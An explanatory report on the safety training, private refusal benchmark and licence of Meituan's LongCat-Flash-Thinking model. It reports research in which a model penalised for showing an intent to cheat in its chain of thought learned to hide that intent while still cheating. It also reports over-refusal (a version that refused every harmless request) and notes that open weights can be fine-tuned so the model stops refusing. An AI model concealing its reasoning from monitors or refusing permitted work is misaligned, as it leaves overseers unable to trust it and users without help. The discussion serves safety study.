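# Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking Report (September 2025): Safety Training, Safety Tests and Stated Limits

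## The model, its documents and the limits they state

LongCat-Flash-Thinking is a large language model that the Chinese company Meituan released in September 2025. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, or weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output), and run or alter the model without asking Meituan. It is also a reasoning model, trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Meituan released it with a technical report, *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), or the Thinking report for short, and a model card, a short page that the LongCat team published alongside the weights. Both documents contain claims about safety, by which Meituan mostly means how the model responds to harmful requests.

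### Meituan and its models

Meituan is best known for delivering food. Wang Xing founded it in 2010 as a group-discount site, and it now also sells groceries, hotel rooms and travel. VentureBeat reported that it had more than 770 million customers a year and 14.5 million merchants on its platform. Its in-house AI group, the LongCat team, was little known abroad until it published LongCat-Flash-Chat on 1 September 2025. Caixin covered the release in *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025). By April 2026 Meituan listed 19 LongCat models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, including some that generate images and video. In August 2026 Wang told investors that the company would not become a "token factory" and that its models were there to support its main business, according to 秦's *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (2026).

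Meituan announced LongCat-Flash-Thinking on 22 September 2025, three weeks after the Chat model. *美团发布高效推理模型LongCat-Flash-Thinking,聚焦高复杂度任务* (李, 2025) reported the announcement the same day. VentureBeat's dates for the two releases, 30 August and 23 September, are off by a day or two. A second version of the Thinking report, dated 7 November 2025, has 24 pages.

Meituan has since released much larger models. Shen's *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026) gave the size of LongCat-2.0, released in June 2026, as 1.6 trillion parameters, and TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026) reported its successor on 2 November. The 2025 weights remain in circulation because copies that others have already made cannot be recalled.

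LongCat-Flash-Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters. Such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing component that selects a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The other experts are not used for that token, so the model needs far less computation than its total size suggests. The number of parameters used per token varies between 18.6 and 31.3 billion and averages about 27 billion, roughly a twentieth of the total.

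In practice, running the model still requires owning or renting a powerful server. In LMSYS's *LongCat-Flash*, a guide to running the equally large Chat model, the LongCat team specifies at least eight Nvidia H20 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each for a compressed version of the weights. The uncompressed weights need sixteen H800s.

Meituan developed LongCat-Flash-Chat and LongCat-Flash-Thinking differently from the same base model, LongCat-Flash-Base, which it described in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), or the Chat report. The Chat model replies without a long chain of thought, and Meituan labels it "non-thinking" in its model card, *LongCat-Flash-Chat*. The Thinking model can produce very long outputs. It averaged 19,653 tokens on problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, working without tools.

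To produce this behaviour, the LongCat team first trained the base model further on mathematics, science and programming problems. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The scorer is often another model, called a reward model. For mathematics and science, the LongCat team's reward model compares each answer with a reference solution. Creative writing has no reference solution, so the team scores it with a different reward model, trained on human and model preferences between answers. Code needs no reward model because the team can run it.

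The team ran this reinforcement learning separately for science and mathematics, for code, and for tool use. It then combined the parameters of the three resulting models into one (model fusion) and finished with a round of general reinforcement learning. The team included safety training in two stages, the supervised fine-tuning and the final round.

### Where safety appears

Developers write technical reports mainly for other researchers, to explain how they built a model and how well it performs. No rule sets what a report must contain. A model card appears on the download page and gives prospective users the scores, the prompt format, the licence and any cautions.

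Some laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also publish system cards, which discuss risk at length. A typical system card covers whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, how easily users can persuade it to answer a request it has refused, and how the laboratory judged the risks of release. Outside testers often contribute. The LongCat card refers readers to the technical report for further detail, but not to a system card, and neither of Meituan's two documents contains assessments of this kind. The available safety information comes from the technical report, which is about how to train a strong reasoning model.

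In the second version of the Thinking report, safety comes up in these places:

| Place | Content | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | One sentence: the final round of reinforcement learning improves "robustness, safety, and human alignment" | 20 words |
| Final training stage | One sentence: this round should also keep safety from getting worse after model fusion | 35 words |
| Benchmark description | The four categories of the safety test, the origin of its queries, and a line naming accuracy as the metric | 85 words |
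| Results table | Scores for Harmful, Criminal, Misinformation and Privacy | 4 rows of 28 |
| Results text | One paragraph on the model's lead over its competitors | 70 words |
| Appendix on fine-tuning data | Three sentences on the content safety policy, Meituan's internal scheme for sorting queries and choosing a type of response, and on over-refusal | 90 words |

Apart from this, the word "safety" appears in two lists, one of benchmark types and one of training topics. The prose on safety comes to about 300 words, around 3 per cent of a text that runs to more than 9,000 words without the references and the list of contributors. The section on training infrastructure is roughly four times as long as all the material on safety. Neither the abstract nor the list of three "core contributions" mentions safety.

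Safety is more prominent in the results table, where it takes up a seventh of the rows, than in the text. Readers who skim the tables, as most probably do, will therefore get a stronger impression of the safety work than the detail in the text supports.

That table lists two tests under "Alignment". IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit formatting and content instructions, and Arena-Hard grades how helpful its replies are on difficult user queries. The label could mislead, because "alignment" in AI safety usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, which is broader than what these tests measure. Neither test has much to do with whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so a good score on either is no evidence that it does.

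The model card repeats the four safety scores and the remark about the final round of training, and adds little beyond a passage of cautions under the heading "Usage Considerations".

The LongCat-Flash-Thinking report discusses safety in about 300 words, with only a sentence or two on most points of method, which limits what an outsider can check. Meituan may still have done more than this short account shows, since a policy with more than 40 safety categories, and human annotators improving the responses, would take a fair amount of work.

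### The limits that Meituan states

The Thinking report has no section on limitations, though many research papers include one. Its conclusion lists the innovations in training and ends with the hope that the release will advance research on reasoning models. The conclusion mentions no weaknesses in the finished model or risks from releasing it.

The phrase "critical limitation" occurs once, about the base model's poor handling of complex reasoning. The LongCat team blames the training data, which is mostly general text and contains few worked-out chains of thought, even in its scientific portion. The team states this limitation at the start of a chapter to introduce the remedy, which was extra training on mathematics, science and code.

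The team concedes small drawbacks in its methods but mentions none in how the finished model behaves with users. It warns that its grading of general-knowledge answers may produce slightly higher scores than other developers have published, because it accepts a correct answer in any wording. It also admits that reusing older samples during reinforcement learning makes the training data more out of date on average, but argues that the gain in efficiency is worth it.

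The team also does not dwell on weak results. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, LongCat-Flash-Thinking scored 89.3 per cent, the lowest of the seven models compared. The team describes it as "rivaling" Alibaba's Qwen3, which scored 91.4 per cent. That description is defensible because the gap is only about two points. But readers looking for the model's limits have to find them in the table, which covers only the abilities Meituan chose to measure.

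This leaves the "Usage Considerations" in the LongCat card as the only general statement of limits. It opens with the disclaimer that Meituan has not "specifically designed or comprehensively evaluated" the model "for every possible downstream application", meaning every use others might build on it. The same is true of every released language model, and the disclaimer doesn't indicate which applications Meituan had in mind or which ones worried it.

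In the model card, Meituan also tells developers to take into account the "known limitations of large language models", and gives one example, "performance variations across different languages". Neither document gives scores by language, for safety or for anything else, or identifies the languages of the safety queries. A developer therefore can't tell from them whether the model refuses a request in Swahili as reliably as the same request in Chinese. The caution is sensible, but developers would have to run their own tests to act on it.

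Developers should "carefully assess accuracy, safety, and fairness" before using the model in sensitive or high-risk situations. Complying with the law, including rules on data protection, privacy and content safety, is "the responsibility of developers and downstream users".

The same wording appears in the Chat model's card and in *LongCat Video*, Meituan's card for a model that generates video. Even the video model's card refers to the known limitations of large language models. The passage is boilerplate. It is reasonable as a general warning, but it can't be based on anything Meituan learned by testing LongCat-Flash-Thinking.

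### The licence and who carries the responsibility

Meituan released the weights under the MIT License, a common software licence. The text, reproduced in SPDX's *MIT License*, lets anyone who obtains a copy use it, including commercially, and modify, publish, distribute, sublicense or sell it, free of charge and "without restriction".

According to *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a commentary for programmers, the grant's only condition is that anyone who passes the material on must include the copyright notice and the licence text. Two other clauses protect the licensor. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, the recipient takes the software "as is", with no warranty of any kind, and the authors accept no liability for any claim or damage that arises from its use.

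The MIT License has no list of forbidden uses, and Meituan did not add one. Some other developers of open-weight models attach an acceptable-use policy with such a list, which gives them at least a contractual ground for objecting to misuse. The "Usage Considerations" in the model card end by stating that nothing in the card alters or restricts the MIT terms, so a company that ignores the advice to assess safety before deployment does not breach any agreement with Meituan. The card's one reservation is that the licence grants no rights to Meituan's trademarks or patents.

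Suppose a software firm downloads the model and builds a chatbot for a clinic's patients. The firm has to check whether the medical answers are right, whether the model behaves as well in the patients' language as it did in Meituan's tests, and whether the service complies with privacy law. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the licence is meant to protect Meituan from any claim, though a court or regulator might not treat the disclaimer as decisive, especially for an injured patient who never agreed to it. The firm also can't begin its checks by repeating Meituan's own safety test, because the queries are private.

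The licence gives the same freedom to people with worse aims. Someone could fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests, then publish the result for others to download, and the licence would permit this as long as the notice stayed in place. The law might still forbid what they then did with the model. The downloaded weights include Meituan's safety training by default, but a capable user can remove it.

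Meituan keeps more control where it runs the model itself, on its website longcat.ai and through a paid or free API. There it could filter requests, block accounts or swap in a corrected version. Neither document describes any such measures, so their safety evidence covers only the model, not a service built around it.

VentureBeat repeated Meituan's caution that developers should assess safety and fairness before using the model in sensitive settings. But the same article told corporate security teams that the high safety scores "offer reassurance" that adopting such models does not add to an organisation's risk. Meituan produced those scores itself, using queries that no customer has seen, and they were not designed to measure the risk of any particular deployment.

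## How the model was trained to refuse or comply

Meituan trained LongCat-Flash-Thinking to handle harmful requests mainly through supervised fine-tuning on examples drawn from the company's content safety policy. Later training focused mostly on other skills, and Meituan did not publish any measurement of whether the model still refused harmful requests after each stage.

### The content safety policy

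The policy has more than 40 safety categories and five response types: comply, comply with guideline, soft refuse, soft refuse with guideline, and hard refuse. Meituan had already used it for LongCat-Flash-Chat, and that model's report, the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, describes it more fully.

Neither report defines the response types. A hard refusal is usually a short statement that the model can't help, while a soft refusal is gentler and takes some account of the user's situation. "With guideline" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the response includes advice, such as where to find help, or that reviewers had to follow a written instruction for that category.

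The LongCat team turned the policy into training data in two steps. It first gathered queries from general text collections, Meituan's internal reports on business risks, government question-and-answer material, and hostile prompts written by language models. Software sorted the queries into categories, and people checked the labels. For the Thinking model, the team trained a small model to do the sorting. The team then matched each query to a response type and generated a suitable response. People evaluated each response before it became a training example.

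The business reports are an unusual source and probably a useful one, because a delivery company encounters fraud and disputes that a public collection of harmful prompts would not include.

In an invented example, a user asks, "A courier was rude to me. How do I find his home address from his phone number?" The small model might label the query a privacy violation, and a person would confirm the label. If the policy prescribes a soft refusal with guideline, a language model would draft a reply that declines to trace the courier and explains how to complain to the delivery company, and a reviewer might cut a line of moralising. The query and finished reply would then go into the fine-tuning data, from which LongCat-Flash-Thinking would learn to produce similar replies. If the small model had mislabelled the query as an ordinary customer complaint and nobody had noticed, the reply used for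 training might have helped the user find the address.

The category and response type in this example are guesses, because Meituan has not published its list of categories, its criteria for assigning a response, or any sample of the data. It also doesn't give the number of safety examples, though it reports several hundred thousand science and mathematics examples. It deliberately over-represented science and code in the final mixture, which would have reduced the share of other data.

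Meituan also published no accuracy figure for the small safety classifier. It did publish one for the reward model that grades mathematics and science answers, which was right 98.8 per cent of the time on a set labelled by people, against 80.9 per cent for a simpler rule-based grader. The classifier's small size alone is not a reason for concern. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a model that classifies content by reasoning about a written policy, and notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform that model. Accuracy depends heavily on the labels, and Meituan doesn't say how many it had or how often its checkers disagreed.

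It is also unclear whether the safety examples contained a chain of thought. Including reasoning can teach a model to check a request against a rule before answering. Without it, the model mostly learns what a refusal looks like. LongCat-Flash-Chat wrote most of the candidate responses for the general fine-tuning data. If it also drafted the safety responses, the Thinking model may have learned some of its good and bad response patterns.

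### What Meituan borrowed from OpenAI

The LongCat team credits the framework behind its policy to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a 2024 paper by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI. In that paper, a content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy assigns each kind of request a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. The experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Meituan's scheme looks like a larger version of OpenAI's, with many more categories and two extra response types.

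But the OpenAI group's main innovation was in reinforcement learning. Developers often ask people to rate whole responses and train a reward model on the ratings, but people use their own judgement where the instructions are vague. In one of the group's experiments, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

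Mu and colleagues instead broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. Rules then rank the combinations. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, a brief and polite refusal ranks first, a judgmental one ranks lower, and compliance ranks last. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these estimates feed into the reward:

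R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only to predict what people find helpful. Each φ is a number describing the response, usually one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. The group generated four responses of varying quality to each request and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked them correctly. People labeled only 518 responses, which the group used to refine the grader's instructions.

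Human evaluators who did not know which model had written each response then compared three versions:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The version trained on human safety ratings was the safest by the first measure, but it refused about one in seven harmless requests. An earlier attempt refused every harmless request in the group's evaluation set and received a "perfect" safety score. That attempt's training data contained too few examples that ranked a needless refusal low.

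These results can't be applied to LongCat. Both of Meituan's reports describe using the policy to produce responses for the model to imitate, and neither mentions a rule-based reward. Mu and colleagues tested a similar approach by fine-tuning a model on ideal responses but leaving the rules out of reinforcement learning. Safety improved moderately over the helpfulness-only version, but less than with the full method. Their paper is therefore stronger evidence for Meituan's way of organising the problem than for the training that followed.

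*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* adds a sentence on over-refusal that is not in the Chat report's account of the policy. Because needless refusals make a model less helpful, the team also improved its refusals by "carefully processing the general-purpose queries". That could mean adding harmless queries that sound dangerous, or removing bad refusals from ordinary data. One such harmless query, to pair with the invented courier query, would be "A courier posted my home address online. What can I do?", which uses much the same vocabulary but deserves a full answer. Meituan gives no over-refusal score, so readers can't tell how well the processing worked.

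### Three specialists and a merger

After fine-tuning, the LongCat team trained separate specialist models for science, code and tool use because mixing the three domains had made them interfere with one another. The team attributes the interference to differences between the responses each domain requires, including their length. It rewarded the specialists mainly for correct solutions, and its description of the training queries doesn't mention safety. Training a model in mathematics doesn't necessarily weaken its refusals, but if they did weaken, the rewards Meituan describes would not have corrected them.

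The team also removed a penalty that commonly limits such drift. Its reinforcement-learning algorithm is adapted from GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO normally penalizes the model more as its output probabilities move further from those of the fine-tuned model. The team dropped this penalty because the usual way of calculating it biases the training signal, and because it welcomed larger changes to the model. It kept limits on individual updates, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

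Evidence from other models is mixed on whether reasoning training weakens refusals. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open models from thirteen families, not including LongCat, on five public safety datasets. The three safest were, like LongCat-Flash-Thinking, reasoning models with a mixture-of-experts design. The researchers suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to reconsider before it answers. But the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 were consistently less safe than the models they started from.

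A reasoning model can be very safe, but learning to reason doesn't by itself make it so. The DeepSeek models are only loosely comparable to LongCat's specialists because they learned by imitation rather than reinforcement. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should make safety an explicit constraint or a central objective in later training. Meituan doesn't describe doing this for the three specialists.

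To merge the specialists, the team calculated a task vector for each specialist i, a list of how much reinforcement learning had changed every parameter:

τ_i = θ_RL,i − θ_SFT

Here θ_RL,i stands for the specialist's parameters and θ_SFT for those of the fine-tuned model from which all three began. Simply adding the three sets of changes could let one domain swamp the others, or let opposing changes cancel out. The team took three steps to reduce such conflicts:

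1. **Normalise.** It rescaled the task vectors so that a specialist with larger changes would not dominate.
2. **Drop.** It discarded some of the changes as redundant, using a technique called dropout.
3. **Erase.** Where the specialists had moved a parameter in opposite directions, it removed the changes in the minority direction.

Suppose mathematics training raised one parameter by 0.4, code training raised it by 0.2, and tool training lowered it by 0.1. The last step would delete the decrease and keep the two increases.

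Much of the safety training probably survives this procedure. All three specialists started from the fine-tuned parameters, which produce the model's refusals, and discarding a change moves a parameter back towards its fine-tuned value. But there was no safety specialist, so no task vector represents changes made to improve refusals. If a parameter matters for both refusing and programming, the procedure accounts only for programming. The combined changes could also weaken refusals that each specialist had kept.

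Meituan supports its claim that the merger worked with a chart of performance in reasoning, coding and tool use, which includes no safety scores. The company used the same general approach, training specialist models separately and then merging them, for the model in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), released the following January.

### The final round of training

The LongCat team evidently thought the merger might damage safety, because it says the final round of reinforcement learning was meant to improve creative writing and instruction following and to "prevent any regression of core competencies like safety after fusion". The round used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The queries came from open-source collections and language models, and the team removed near-duplicates and selected for quality and difficulty.

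The team doesn't say that these queries included any harmful requests, though given the stated purpose, some may well have been included. But selecting for difficulty could have removed plain harmful requests that the model already refused, which are the ones needed to check whether basic refusals were still intact.

The reward model for open-ended tasks, such as creative writing and general-knowledge questions, learned from preference data. The team doesn't say whether that data covered refusals. Mu and colleagues found that their helpfulness-only reward model could not separate an ideal refusal from a poor one, or even from a response containing the forbidden material. If Meituan's reward model had the same limitation, the final round would have given LongCat-Flash-Thinking little direct guidance on when to refuse.

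More encouragingly, the same OpenAI experiments found that reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone made the model somewhat safer, although the data contained no unsafe requests. The group guessed that the training encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. Meituan's final round could have made its model safer in a similar way, even without safety queries.

Meituan had its own safety test but published scores only for the finished model. Testing the model before the merger, after it and after the final round would have shown whether refusals weakened and whether the final round repaired them. High final scores could equally mean that the repair succeeded or that the merger did no damage.

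### A reward model that reads only the answer

During reinforcement learning on open-ended requests, the LongCat team removes the chain of thought from LongCat-Flash-Thinking's responses before the reward model scores them, leaving only the final answer. The team mentions this in passing, gives no reason for it and doesn't present it as a safety measure. The motive may have been practical, since chains of thought can run to many thousands of tokens and users mostly judge the answer.

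Still, the choice may have a safety benefit. A chain of thought can help people monitor a model, because a plan to cheat or help with something harmful may appear there in plain words. If training punishes such passages, the model may learn to leave them out without changing its behavior.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced this effect on purpose in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on its tasks, and the model learned to hide the intention while it went on cheating. The researchers advised developers against putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought.

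Meituan's reward model can't create that pressure directly, because it isn't given the reasoning. LongCat's chain of thought may still be an unreliable record of how the model reaches its answers, because rewarding an answer also strengthens the reasoning that led to it, whatever that reasoning contained. The team had also already shaped the style of the reasoning during fine-tuning by choosing examples partly for their length and "reflection density", presumably a measure of how often the reasoning revisits earlier steps.

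The drawback is that the model isn't penalized for harmful material in its chain of thought. In the invented courier case, the chain of thought could list several ways to trace an address from a phone number before the model politely refuses. The reward model would score only the refusal, but anyone running the open weights can read the whole output, including the list.

Li and colleagues count a response like that as unsafe because their tests require both the reasoning and the answer to be free of harmful content. A developer who deploys LongCat-Flash-Thinking could hide the chain of thought from users or run a separate filter over it. Neither would stop someone from downloading the weights and reading the reasoning.

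## The safety test and its results

Meituan tested LongCat-Flash-Thinking and six rival reasoning models on a private set of risky queries. Its model came first in three of the four categories, while the three American models did badly in two of them. Meituan hasn't published enough about the test to determine why, but the pattern of scores and some outside research narrow down the possible explanations.

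### How the test worked

The LongCat team reused the four categories from its test of LongCat-Flash-Chat:

| Category | Examples that Meituan gives |
|---|---|
| Harmful | Violence, hate speech, insults, harassment, self-harm, adult content |
| Criminal | Illegal activities, terrorism, underage violations |
| Misinformation | Misinformation, disinformation, unsafe practices |
| Privacy | Privacy violation, infringement |

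The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* also listed hallucination, meaning invented facts, under Misinformation. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* does not use the word, although it says the team followed the earlier test. The difference could affect the grading, because refusing is a sensible response to a request for a fake news story but not to an ordinary factual question that models often get wrong.

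The team assembled the queries itself, and people then checked that each was sound and in the right category. Keeping the queries private prevents outsiders from repeating the test, but published queries can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

Meituan names "accuracy" as the metric but doesn't define it. Given the invented query about finding a courier's home address, one model might refuse in a sentence, another might decline but explain how to complain to the delivery company, and a third might discuss in general terms how people trace addresses, without giving usable steps. A strict grader would pass only the bare refusal, while a lenient one might pass all three. Accuracy could also mean giving the type of response that the content safety policy assigns to each kind of query. Meituan doesn't say which rule it used, or whether people or a language model did the grading.

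The report also leaves out the number of queries, their languages, any examples and any margin of error. For a score p on n queries, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 93 per cent would have a margin of about 5 points either way on 100 queries and about 1.6 points on 1,000.

The technical report and the LongCat card give different top-k settings. The report gives 1, which makes the model always choose its most likely next token. The card gives −1, which by convention removes the limit and lets the model answer the same query differently each time. The card is probably right, because the team averaged some mathematics scores over 32 attempts, which would be pointless if every attempt came out the same. The team doesn't give the number of attempts for the safety test. If it made only one per query, a model that refuses a query nine times out of ten could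 easily pass, and the test would miss the tenth answer.

### The scores

| Model | Country | Harmful | Criminal | Misinformation | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | China | 93.7 | 97.1 | 93.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | China | 84.3 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | China | 79.2 | 89.7 | 81.1 | 96.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | China | 70.4 | 88.8 | 67.1 | 97.6 |
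| OpenAI o3 | US | 64.8 | 85.7 | 42.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | US | 56.8 | 87.3 | 41.9 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 44.3 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 95.0 |

All figures are percentages. The LongCat team claims "state-of-the-art performance in refusing to answer harmful or unethical queries", and the table supports this claim for three categories. LongCat-Flash-Thinking leads the runner-up by 9.4 points in Harmful, 4.4 in Criminal and 11.9 in Misinformation. It also has the best simple average, about 96 per cent against 89 for Qwen3.

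The team also calls this strength "consistent across all sub-categories", which overstates the results. In Privacy, LongCat-Flash-Thinking ties with GPT-5-Thinking behind Qwen3 and o3, and the team's discussion of the results omits that score. The 1.2-point shortfall is trivial, though, because the Privacy set may contain only about 80 queries, in which case the gap is a single query.

The 4.4-point lead in Criminal could easily be chance if that category had 100 queries, but almost certainly not if it had 1,000. The 51-point gap between LongCat-Flash-Thinking and GPT-5-Thinking in Misinformation is far too large to be chance with either number of queries.

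LongCat-Flash-Thinking failed about one in sixteen Harmful queries and one in fourteen Misinformation queries by Meituan's own standard. Meituan doesn't describe those failures, and a mildly rude joke would count as much as detailed encouragement of self-harm.

The most striking result in the table is that every Chinese model scores higher than every American one in the Harmful, Criminal and Misinformation categories. Privacy scores do not split by country in this way.

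### Outside tests

No outside group appears to have published a safety test of LongCat-Flash-Thinking. The nearest substitute is a test of a related model, LongCat-Flash-Chat. In *LiveSecBench*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared it with 56 other models on 852 questions in Chinese. They had a language model change the scenario or the victim in known attack prompts while keeping the malicious aim. Some questions ask directly, while others disguise the aim, for instance as academic research or in coded language.

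The researchers ran the comparison as a tournament. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the responses of two models at a time, and each result changed both models' Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and its new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. Beating a strong opponent therefore earns more than beating a weak one. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100, so a score of 64 shows relative standing and not the share of safe responses.

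LongCat-Flash-Chat came 13th overall, and seventh among the open models. GPT-5 came second, just behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Dimension | Questions | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | LongCat-Flash-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | 200 | 88.3 | 77.3 | 73.6 |
| Fairness and bias | 207 | 87.8 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Privacy | 219 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| Truthfulness | 102 | 61.2 | 68.0 | 59.5 |
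| Mental health | 124 | 98.6 | 71.6 | 39.2 |
| Overall | 852 | 82.2 | 68.0 | 64.2 |

LongCat-Flash-Chat's result is respectable apart from its mental-health score, which is the lowest of any model in the top twenty. The mental-health questions test whether a model gives safe support to someone in distress, so a curt refusal would probably lose.

The judge was also one of the models tested, finishing eighth, which could have introduced some bias. The researchers checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.5 per cent of them. A bigger problem for this report is that LongCat-Flash-Thinking had different fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from its sibling model, so it could be safer or less safe.

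Other testing programmes provide less information. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models in July 2025, before Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Chat. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, the developer of GLM, and that CAICT rated two of the models high-risk. CAICT planned another round for June and July 2026, but it has published most of its past results without naming the models.

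Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, monitors models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its summary of the results for the third quarter of 2025, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, doesn't mention Meituan. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has assessed the cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a later open-weight Chinese model. A comparable assessment of LongCat-Flash-Thinking would be more informative than Meituan's four scores.

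### Why the American models scored so low

Two other test results count against the possibility that the American models really are less safe. GPT-5 came second in LiveSecBench, which is hard to reconcile with a general safety gap of 37 or 51 points. Concordia AI also found that only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 in a test of resistance to 31 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

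The evidence on Gemini is less clear. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked 26 models in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted better than DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-32B. Meituan's table shows the opposite order, although it covers different DeepSeek and Qwen models. But a preview of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked only 31st in LiveSecBench, so Meituan may have found a real weakness in Gemini.

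A second possibility is that the test matches the policy Meituan used to train its model. Meituan wrote the policy, built training examples from it, chose the test queries and presumably decided what counted as a correct response. Unlike the other models, LongCat-Flash-Thinking was trained to give the responses Meituan wanted. This could produce a large gap even if nobody cheated or copied test queries into the training data.

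Differences between national rules could add to the effect. *AIR-Bench 2024* measured how often models refused requests in risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. Refusal rates were low for adult content, erotic material and some types of defamation, which Chinese rules cover but the American rules in the study do not. Meituan counts adult content as Harmful. If the Harmful category contains many requests for erotic stories, a model whose developer permits some of them would lose points for answers that don't help anyone hurt another person.

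China's official standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists 31 types of content risk. Meituan's four headings are much broader. Its policy of more than 40 categories is closer in detail, but Meituan doesn't map either onto the official list. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) gives "promotion of ethnic hatred" and "gender discrimination" as examples from the list in an earlier version of the requirements. The first would fit under Meituan's hate speech, but gender discrimination doesn't appear among its published examples. The same study identifies violation of image rights as a risk particular to Chinese rules, and Meituan may include this under "infringement".

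The standard applies to companies that offer AI services to the public and took effect on 1 November 2025, after the model's release. It requires at least 90 per cent of sampled output to be free of the listed risks. All four of LongCat-Flash-Thinking's scores are above 90, but the model might not meet this requirement, because the test's questions and grading may differ from the standard's. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, and their models come second and third in Meituan's test. This is weak evidence that Chinese developers train towards similar rules.

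National rules can't fully explain the scores, and Meituan's particular policy may matter more. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as badly as the American models in Meituan's test of LongCat-Flash-Chat. GPT-5 did very well on LiveSecBench's public-safety questions, which its designers based on Chinese law.

The metric could also favour refusal over a careful partial answer, since a grader looking for a refusal would mark many such answers wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give answers of this kind, using a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Older training taught a model to judge whether the user's intent was harmful and then either comply or refuse. Under the newer method, the reward falls with the severity of any unsafe content in the output and rises with the output's helpfulness. When asked about a topic with both good and bad uses, GPT-5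 is supposed to give general information and leave out the steps that would make harm easier. OpenAI reports that this training made GPT-5 safer than o3 on such requests and also more helpful.

Meituan's table allows a rough check of this explanation because it includes both OpenAI models. GPT-5-Thinking scores 8 points below o3 in Harmful, which fits. But the two are less than a point apart in Misinformation, and GPT-5-Thinking is slightly ahead in Criminal. OpenAI's change of method therefore explains little of the gap in Misinformation, where o3 had already scored only 42.7. A metric that penalises partial answers could still explain that gap if o3 and Gemini also gave many of them. Other researchers are moving in the same direction as OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

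The American models' lower scores most likely result from a combination of Meituan's policy and its grading, with perhaps some real weakness in Gemini. The models can refuse, as they score between 95 and 100 per cent in Privacy and between 77 and 87 per cent in Criminal. They fall behind mainly in Harmful and Misinformation, where developers disagree more about what a model should decline and where a corrective answer is often better than refusing.

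Meituan could largely settle the question by publishing a sample of the failed responses for outsiders to grade without knowing which model wrote them. If the American models are less safe, the graders should find usable instructions or abuse. If the gap comes from a policy mismatch, the failures should cluster in subjects such as adult content, and the gap should shrink when the responses are graded against another developer's policy. If the metric favors refusals, many of the failed responses should be cautious and harmless.

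### What the "alignment" scores measure

LongCat-Flash-Thinking's "alignment" scores are 86.9 per cent on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and 69.9 on Arena-Hard, which tests helpfulness. It came fifth of seven on both. An IFEval prompt might ask for a reply of fewer than 100 words with no commas, and a program can check whether the reply complies.

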